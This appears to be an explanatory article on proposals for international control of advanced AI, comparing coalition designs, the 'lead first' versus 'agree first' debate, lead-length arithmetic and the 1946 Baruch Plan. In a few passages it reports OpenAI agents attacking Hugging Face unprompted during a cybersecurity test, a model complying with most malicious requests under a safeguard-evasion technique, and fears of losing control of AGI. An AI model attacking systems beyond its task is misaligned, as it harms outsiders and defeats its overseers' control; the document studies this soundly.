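# International control of advanced AI: proposals that begin with a leading group and extend to other countries

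## What these proposals have in common

Several proposals for the international control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have two stages. In the first, a few states, called the founding group, set up a control regime, which is a set of agreed limits on AI development with checks and penalties that bind its members. They write the first rules for the most powerful AI systems, and under those rules they either build such systems together or stop anyone from building them. In the second stage, called extension, the founding group tries to bring other countries under the rules, usually with rewards for accepting them and costs for staying out. The phrase "exporting the regime to the rest of the world" describes this stage and is not the title of any one plan. A country that declines to join or to accept the limits is called a holdout.

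In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that democracies should form a coalition and draw in other countries step by step, making it "more and more attractive to be part of the coalition" and less attractive to stay outside. The coalition would deny chips to Chinese developers, which compete with Anthropic, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the plan as well as a stated fear of authoritarian rule. Researchers at universities and non-profit institutes have arrived at similar designs without that interest, and some of them would include China from the start.

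### Terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) narrows the term to the largest models yet trained that may also threaten national security. Under this definition, regulators would have perhaps five to ten very large companies to watch.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do, though definitions vary. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, adds that the AI must do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) quotes a looser definition, which requires only that AI outperform people at most such work.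 The difference would matter legally, because the draft treaty requires members to replace their interim arrangement within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI has arrived.

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. The main fear about it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. A modern model's behaviour is not written line by line by engineers but comes from an automated training process that sets billions or trillions of numbers, called the model weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can adjust these weights by hand to give the model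 a chosen goal. MIRI, a non-profit, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. The weights are also a target for spies, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Lawmakers like the measure because a company knows the figure before a training run begins, whereas a model's abilities are often discovered only after training or even after release. However, compute is a proxy for ability, and it becomes less accurate over time because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year.

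Large training runs need thousands of specialised AI chips, which very few firms can make. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that controls nuclear exports, has a harder job because each item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The leading chip firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Only about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so controls on these chips would not affect ordinary computing. China is building its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips and SMIC manufactures them.

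A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. Its size depends on what one measures. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

Most of the proposals would verify that each party keeps its commitments by monitoring chips, because a large training run needs a building that is hard to hide. Belfield thinks the biggest run possible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It would need tens of millions of chips of the Nvidia H100 class and draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. An inspector can find a run of that size, but would have much more trouble finding a better algorithm, which a researcher can memorize.

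### Why begin with a few states

The case for international control rests on harm that crosses borders. An engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond human control would not stay in the country whose laboratory produced it. Experts can only guess how likely such harm is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. A smaller event in July 2026 provides firmer evidence. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that the damage was minimal but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet. That forecast is contestable,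 but the incident shows that a fault in one company's systems can harm outsiders who had no say in how the company ran its tests.

Restraint in one country does little to prevent harm that crosses borders. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the present frontier to superintelligence, so a rival might catch up and still be far from the dangerous stage. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reaches the same conclusion, arguing that very low risk requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

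A treaty among all states would address the problem directly, but the nuclear record suggests that governments might not conclude one in time. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, in 1957, but did not agree on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Soviet objections to on-site inspection hindered arms control during the Cold War. Forethought expects a smaller group to agree faster and cites Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and a few partners set up in 1964 and that many more countries later joined. One organisation for carrying telephone calls and television is weak evidence about a technology that governments may come to see as a weapon, but fewer parties do generally have fewer objections to settle.

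A small founding group is unfair to the countries it leaves out. Forethought admits that its own list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to keep one nation from deciding everything alone. The proposals disagree most sharply about whether the founders should include China, whose laboratories are the closest to the American ones in capability. A group of friendly democracies would probably agree fastest, but it would leave China's laboratories uncovered. Including China would cover nearly all frontier development from the first day, but the agreement would have to work between governments that expect each other to cheat.

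### Six proposals compared

The proposals also differ on what the founders do with the most advanced AI. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) sketches an "entente" in which democracies would build it quickly and use their advantage to bargain with everyone else. Intelsat for AGI and MAGIC would have a joint project build it. MIRI's agreement would have nobody build it until researchers know how to do so safely. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and the jurisdictional certification proposed by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) would leave development to companies under national rules that meet a common standard. Trager, Harack and Reuel modelled certification partly on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering.

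| Proposal | Who starts | What is controlled | How others come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entente of democracies (Amodei) | A coalition of democracies | Rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment | They support the coalition and share the benefits; the coalition's military superiority deters those who compete |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Frontier training outside the joint project | They buy equity and accept the rules, or stay outside in good standing, keep to the limits and receive some benefits |
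| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Powerful states, such as the United States and China, with an initial coalition | All advanced AI development outside a single joint facility | Membership is open to all, with shared benefits; non-signatories face export controls |
| US-China agreement (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China | Large training runs, AI chips, and research that leads towards superintelligence | They gain security and access to AI infrastructure; sanctions are available against the reluctant |
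| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | States that agree on minimum standards | How each jurisdiction regulates AI | They earn certification; members can withhold trade and hardware from the uncertified |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The states that supply advanced chips | Exports of state-of-the-art AI chips | They comply with international safeguards and may then import the chips |

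All six proposals rely on the founders' ability to grant or refuse access to chips that almost nobody else makes, whatever other incentives or threats they use. Other countries cannot avoid this dependence by stockpiling, because each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years. The reliance on chips is also a shared weakness. Belfield concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many scattered sites. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the compute threshold over time, which would mean policing ever smaller and more numerous computers.

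No government has adopted any of the six proposals, but American export controls, in force since October 2022, already do part of what the Secure Chips Agreement requires. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

Two plans from 2026 vary the pattern. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, the United States and China start together. Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown", in the words quoted by Axios' *First look* (2026), with companies in several countries continuing to develop AI at a slower pace. Other countries join later and receive data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but no real vote. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, treats this last step as a nice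 gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI. This view can be reconciled with MIRI's estimate that a third country would catch up in a couple of years, because that estimate assumes no enforcement outside the two powers. Under Plan A, they jointly decide where every new chip goes, and the tighter that control is, the less they need other countries' consent.

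Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each AI company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei does not insist on the order, and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

### Alternatives to the pattern

A universal project led by the United Nations would give every state a seat before anyone wrote the rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), three founders of OpenAI proposed such a body, an "IAEA for superintelligence", in spring 2023, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Carnegie itself expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions. In September 2025 the UN held its first Global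 Dialogue on AI Governance, which aimed to align national rules, while the US government kept to a hands-off policy, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* (2025). Forethought grants that a UN project would be more legitimate than a coalition and more likely to include China, but considers it less feasible and at risk of deadlock in the Security Council.

Dominance by one state is the opposite case. A single government, most plausibly the American one, builds the most powerful AI, and other countries have to accept the result. Decisions would be quicker and secrets easier to keep, but nothing outside that country would restrain whoever controlled the AI. A control regime can be close to dominance, and a fair test of the difference is whether the rules that later members accept also bind the states that wrote them. Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52%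 of the votes in the project, though major decisions would need a larger share. The 2024 entente proposal only marginally belongs in this group, because it calls for rivals to stop competing and contains little about limits on the founders.

Under regulated private development, companies keep control of AI, subject to domestic law but no international regime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes such legislation for the United States, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successors. Forethought considers it an advantage that power stays more dispersed than in a government project. It still leans tentatively towards an international project, because companies that race one another leave little time to deal with misalignment. Modelling by Lifland's group suggests that if the waiting period began in January 2027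 and covered every improvement to a model, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, with wide uncertainty either way.

The United States also promotes AI exports, but its customers acquire products, whereas a country that joins a control regime accepts limits on what it may build. Amodei draws a similar contrast when he argues that AI is too consequential to treat as an instrument of trade policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 asked two government departments to work with industry on "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards for allies. Officials want other countries to build on American rather than Chinese technology and urge them not to pursue centralised global regulation, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion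 Work* that such sales could give frontier capabilities to countries at risk of being left behind while securing an American-led AI ecosystem. Export promotion and international control can conflict, because a government that has bought advanced chips without conditions has less reason to accept conditions later, at least until those chips go out of date.

### The decisions a designer faces

The designers of such a regime must first decide whether to negotiate early, while rivals are still close and have something to trade, or after the founders have built a large lead. They must then choose the founders and find a way to restrain the strongest of them. The founders have to agree on what members may train and research, and on ways to check compliance that don't depend on trust. Until they do, they can't tell a later joiner what it would receive or give up. Governments will compare the offer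 with what they could gain by staying out, and some will refuse. The founders therefore need to decide beforehand how far they would go against a country that develops dangerous AI on its own, from withholding chips to sanctions or disruption. The terms for China come last because they depend on all the earlier decisions. China could be a founder, a late joiner, a country in good standing that keeps to the limits without joining, or the most capable holdout.

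## Deciding whether to build a lead first or agree first

The founders of a control regime can approach their strongest rival early, while the two sides are close in capability, or wait until the founders are far ahead. Agreeing first means bringing the rival under the rules before anyone has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority great enough to dominate the world. Building a lead first means widening the founders' advantage until the rival does better by accepting their terms than by competing. It is hard to do both, because a rival that sees the founders widening their lead for years will come to expect the worst, while long negotiations may give it time to catch up.

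### The entente strategy

The best-known proposal for building a lead first comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy (the carrot). Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that supplied other countries with civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same offer than continuing to compete. Amodei thinks that even a temporary advantage could be enough, but the coalition would then have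 to win its adversaries' agreement before the advantage ran out.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei still wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries, but his list of goals for the coalition doesn't repeat the call to scale quickly. Members would instead adopt compatible safety rules, including outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. They would defend one another against hostile AI and cooperate on job losses, while each state kept full authority over its own affairs. Like-minded democracies would join first, and countries "less naturally aligned" could follow once they were prepared to meet the coalition's standards. Ideally, every country would eventually join. If some regimes stayed committed to repression, the coalition would contain and outcompete them.

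One of those standards would be very hard for China to accept. Members have to reject AI-powered repression and put safeguards against it into their own law and practice, so joining requires changes in how a government treats its citizens. The 2024 strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* had already raised this problem. The commentary *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* interprets that strategy as a plan to use AI against autocracies' censorship and so help democratise them. A ruling party that interpreted it the same way would think it was bargaining over its own survival. The American and Soviet governments managed to limit missiles in the 1970s partly because neither made changes to the other's political system a condition of the agreement.

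A critical essay in *Current Affairs* rejects what it describes as the premise that good democracies have to stop bad autocracies, and points to the recent conduct of the American government. This objection is stronger against building a lead first than against agreeing first, because only its own institutions would restrain a coalition with military superiority over everyone else. Amodei accepts part of the worry, since he also wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement.

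Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month before Amodei's essay, describes one scenario for success and one for failure. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. China doesn't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set the rules. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies and state agencies adopt AI faster than their American counterparts, and China sells cheap, good-enough systems across the developing world.

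The two scenarios differ mainly in how much computing power Chinese laboratories can get. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese laboratories have stayed close with smuggled chips and by remotely using data centres abroad, which is possible because American export law covers only the sale of chips. They also use distillation, training models on the outputs of better ones, which Anthropic says they collect through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies might be able to lock in the 12-to-24-month lead if they closed these channels. Its commercial interest bears on this estimate too, although the disadvantage in chips is well documented.

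### The case against building a lead

In an early reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy a "suicide race". An ordinary arms race at least rewards the winner, but Tegmark thinks that whoever wins a race to AGI will lose control of it, and then both sides will lose everything. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that faster scaling widens this gap. He also argues that training a model not to say harmful things doesn't determine what it is disposed to do. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

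Events since 2024 partly support the premise of Tegmark's argument. Developers can direct today's models well enough to sell them to more than a billion people, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Such incidents show that control is imperfect, but not that the builder of a much stronger system would almost certainly lose control of it, as Tegmark's conclusion requires.

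The two sides disagree about whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule, as a commenter on Tegmark's essay pointed out. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5 to 25% and of lasting authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75%. These are an outsider's guesses, but someone who held those views could reasonably accept a race that Tegmark considers insane.

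Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, as fast as safety standards allow. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give numerical safety guarantees, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then to harmonise them, and finally to cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world". He too would have leading countries impose their rules on others, but China would be one of the leaders. The plan is weakest at the start, when each country holds back AGI without a promise from the other. A government that shared Tegmark's fear would do so anyway, but one that thought its engineers could manage the risk would see a chance to get ahead.

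A second criticism is that building a lead first could create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so that both arm and neither is safer. This could happen even if no one loses control of AI. Tegmark thinks that a Western entente virtually guarantees a Chinese counterpart. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that a government that races because it expects its rival to do so persuades the rival that racing is necessary, and so makes its own prediction come true. The paper cites research from 2025 that found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI. Anthropic replies that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors and is highly motivated to lead. Both may be right, because a state can subsidise an industry heavily without sacrificing safety to reach AGI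 first.

The danger of an attack is probably greatest just before a lead becomes decisive, because a state that expects to fall permanently under a rival's power has a reason to attack while it still can. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that reason is especially strong when the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. The entente strategy has this problem because the coalition attracts other countries by promising to share benefits later, and nobody can make it keep that promise once it has overwhelming force. A treaty between near-equals is more credible because each can resume development if the other cheats.

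A rival can also steal the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They doubted that any company could reach level four within months. China would still need chips and skilled staff to run and improve a stolen model, so a chip shortage would limit what it gained. But if a founding group announced that its power came from a two-year lead, it would show its rival what to steal.

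Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum combine these points in a series of payoff tables for two states. The scores are arbitrary, and only their order is meant to matter.

| What happens | As supporters of racing see it | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner can dominate | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
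| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2 instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced. The second column lowers the score for a mutual race because haste increases several dangers, including misuse, preventive war and nuclear instability. For example, AI might destabilize nuclear deterrence by helping one side locate the other's missile submarines. The third column lowers the score for racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a small lead gains a state very little.

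The argument is weaker at this third step than the paper suggests. The paper says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense, because a state now scores 3 either way if its rival holds back. But if the rival races, a state still scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it never does worse by racing. Only the last column changes the choice. It raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, on the ground that the two states could then cooperate on safety and reduce the risk of war. That makes the game a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate too. Taken literally, these scores favour restraint when a state thinks the probability *p* that its rival will hold back is above 1/3 (the point at which 5*p* exceeds 3*p* + 1 − *p*).

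So the case for agreeing first depends on whether each side can come to expect restraint from the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely such cooperation is, and they concede that few concrete proposals exist for enforcement strong enough to deter cheating. But their paper does show that anything that makes a rival's restraint more believable, such as inspection, can change the game so that racing is no longer in a side's interest.

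### What a lead might buy

Supporters of a lead answer that it makes caution possible. According to Anthropic, when laboratories are evenly matched, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A leader with a year's advantage can stop to investigate a fault. This is a serious answer to Tegmark, because the suicide race he describes is between close competitors, and a coalition far enough ahead would no longer need to race.

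Anthropic adds that the most likely alternative leader would be less careful. In American government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. These figures describe companies that were behind and may have been cutting corners to catch up, so we can't tell from them how a Chinese laboratory would behave if it were ahead.

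However, a leader doesn't have to use its lead to be cautious. A company that is a year ahead can use that year to win customers, and a government can use it to build weapons. The argument for building a lead first therefore depends on a rule, adopted in advance, that requires the leader to use its lead to slow down. Amodei's 2026 essay proposes mandatory testing, which is a partial step towards such a rule, whereas the passage on the entente in *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes only moving fast.

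The other reply is that a lead helps in bargaining. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage in capability, and calls a lead a prerequisite for favourable terms with authoritarian states. A government has little reason to accept limits if it expects to win anyway, but may well want them if it is falling behind. The best evidence for this comes from Chinese executives, who say a shortage of computing power is one of the main constraints on their work. One described the effect of supplying the restricted American chips as "huge, really huge".

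But this is evidence about chips, which the founding group can offer or refuse today, whether its best model is three months ahead or two years. If access to chips would persuade China to negotiate, the founders can use that pressure now, without first winning a race in models. The bargaining argument supports waiting only if China would refuse a fair offer now and accept it later. Anyone who believes that should also explain why China wouldn't respond to falling further behind by stealing more or by building its own chips faster.

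### The arithmetic of a lead

How much caution a lead allows depends on its length and on the speed of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues for METR, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lead of *L* months equals *L*/3.6 doublings, so the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as the follower's.

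Scher and colleagues allowed six months for an American pause in 2025. At the current pace, the length of the tasks AI models can do doubles 1.7 times in six months, which is a factor of 3.2. So if the leader is six months ahead and its best model can do a task that takes a person 24 hours, the follower's best model can do one that takes a person about seven and a half hours.

The newest estimate of the gap is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a public proprietary model first matched the score, on a common index, of the best model whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the best such model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a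 day each day until the next strong Chinese release. A figure taken between releases therefore makes China look further behind than it did on the day of the last release. Raschka also dates Kimi K3.1 Pro from the publication of its weights, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the gap was 52 days.

Other estimates of the gap are larger or smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14. Its average lag for the best open-weight models from any country since January 2026 is four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Business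 Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. The 2.7% is a difference in scores, and even a small difference can take months to close.

| Lead | Months | Doublings | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out (Raschka) | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
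| MIRI's 2025 estimate (Scher and colleagues) | 6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Average Chinese gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Possible future gap (Ahmed) | 9 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Lead in the first scenario for 2028 (Anthropic) | 12–24 | 3.3–6.7 | 10–102 |

The real lead may be longer than 93 days, because Raschka compares only public models and American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open models also seem to do better on tests that their developers can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A planner might therefore assume a lead of between two and nine months. Even nine months is far shorter than the lead that would make the entente's stick decisive. Amodei illustrates the military superiority that AI could give by imagining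 Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen, and he has a three-year lead in mind. At METR's rate, three years is ten doublings, or a factor of about a thousand. These ratios measure software tasks, though, and nobody knows how they convert into military power.

A leader can delay its work by no more than the length of its lead before a rival catches up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and the rival continues at its usual pace. If the leader stops work entirely, the rival catches up after three months. If the leader works at half speed, the rival catches up after six months, but the leader has by then done only three months' worth of full-speed work, so the delay is again three months. In general, a leader that is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of the rival's speed loses its lead after *L*/(1 − *s*) months, and the total delay is always *L*. Amodei's proposed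 wait of 60 to 90 days would use up about two-thirds to nearly all of a 93-day lead if research stopped during the wait.

The founders also can't use the same months of their lead for both caution and bargaining power. Suppose they believe that they must stay 12 months ahead to have power over China. With a 12-month lead they have no time left for caution, and with a 24-month lead they have a year. Those who reply in favour of a lead expect it to provide both safety and bargaining power, but the present gap is hardly large enough for either.

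This simple model leaves out distillation and theft. A rival that learns by distillation slows down when the leader stops releasing better models, so a real pause might last longer than *L*. Theft can shorten the pause by ending the lead overnight.

A change in how fast the leader is improving could matter more than either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that most of the increase probably comes from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

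If the leader kept up double speed and the rival did not speed up at all, a three-month lead would grow to fifteen months within a year. That is a plausible route to Anthropic's first scenario. So far the gap between public models shows no sign of such growth, though the gap between private ones might. But the lead grows because the leader lets AI accelerate AI research, which a cautious developer would want to slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that when development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have less time to use it for safety work. A founding group that builds its lead this way accepts the risk of faster development in the hope that the lead will let it be more cautious later.

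### The Baruch Plan

The one close historical test of an offer made from a commanding lead came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In March a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the government that inspection alone couldn't stop countries from diverting national nuclear programmes to weapons. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them.

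The dispute was over the order of the steps. Under the US proposal, other countries would first accept the authority, open their territory to its inspectors and give up national weapons programmes. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out controls afterwards.

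Each side asked the other to take the risk. In the sequence Baruch proposed, Soviet leaders would have revealed their industry and stopped their own programme while the United States kept its bombs for a period that a Western majority could extend. In Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what was happening inside the Soviet Union, which was closed to outsiders. The Soviet government also refused to give up the veto, its only protection in a body where it expected to lose most votes. The American navy tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the negotiations.

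At the end of December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor a few days earlier, and in August 1949 they tested a bomb, a little over four years after the first American test.

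The four-year American nuclear monopoly, about sixteen times as long as the present public gap in AI, did not get the Soviet Union to accept international control. This counts against the idea that a lead produces agreement by itself, but a supporter of the entente can fairly reply that the United States had little coercive leverage in 1946. It had only about nine bombs, the Soviet army was the strongest in Europe, and Washington never made a serious threat to force acceptance. Stalin had also ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, long before Baruch presented the American plan, and may have been unwilling to accept any agreement that left him without a bomb.

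No one tried the opposite order either. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb existed, and they refused. In September 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, advised President Truman to make a direct offer to Moscow. He warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only deepen Soviet distrust. Truman chose to work through the United Nations instead. An offer from strength failed once, but it is unknown whether an earlier offer would have succeeded.

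The American attempt to keep its nuclear lead is also relevant to AI. During the war, Washington and London set up a joint trust to buy the world's uranium, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need many years to catch up. But Soviet miners found ore in Central Asia and occupied eastern Germany, and spies supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than ore, so today's export controls may last longer than the uranium monopoly did. But espionage may be more rewarding now. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and chemical plants to use the stolen design, whereas a copied AI model is already finished and needs only enough chips to run it.

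AI also differs from the atomic bomb in a way that favours agreement now. The bomb threatened the other side but was never going to escape from the people who built it. If Tegmark is even partly right about loss of control, the United States and China share a danger that the governments of 1946 did not, and the leader has a selfish reason to accept limits. The leader would still have to avoid Baruch's sequence, in which the strongest party disarms last. One remedy would be to pair each stage of inspection with a simultaneous limit on the leader, such as a cap on its largest training runs, so that the rival never has to open its data centres in exchange for only a promise.

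## Choosing the founding members and limiting the strongest one

The founders of a control regime must be able to achieve its goal. A group trying to build AGI needs money, chips and researchers, while a group trying to prevent AGI needs to include the countries most able to build it. Both need the United States, or at least its chips, but the United States is also the member the others would find hardest to restrain. Baruch's plan let the strongest party give up its advantage last, and the same problem can arise among allies.

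### Four founding groups

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI starts with the United States and its allies, while Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership of middle powers without the United States or China. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty for all countries, with a core group adopting its safety rules first.

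| Founders | How they decide | What restrains the strongest member |
|---|---|---|
| United States and eight others (Forethought) | Votes in proportion to equity, with two thirds needed for major decisions | The two-thirds rule, shared kill switches and divided model weights |
| United States and China (Scher and colleagues) | Consensus | The other member's veto and its own inspectors |
| Middle powers (Abecassis and colleagues) | The founders would settle this themselves | No member is dominant, but all depend on American chips |
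| A core group, not yet named (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | A political council without a voting rule | Nothing specific so far |

An agreement between the United States and China would leave no close rival outside. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that includes both countries and acts only by consensus. The council would appoint a director-general for four years to lead a technical body that runs the regime day to day, and either country could veto that body's decisions. Each country would also keep checking the other with its own inspectors and intelligence services, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties, so neither would have to rely on a neutral agency. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement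 with the United States and the IAEA.

Giving each country a veto protects it from the other, but also makes the existing rules harder to change. The regime would have to keep lowering its compute threshold as algorithms improved. In an emergency the director-general can lower it at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve. A government that wanted more capable AI could prevent a lasting reduction by withholding approval.

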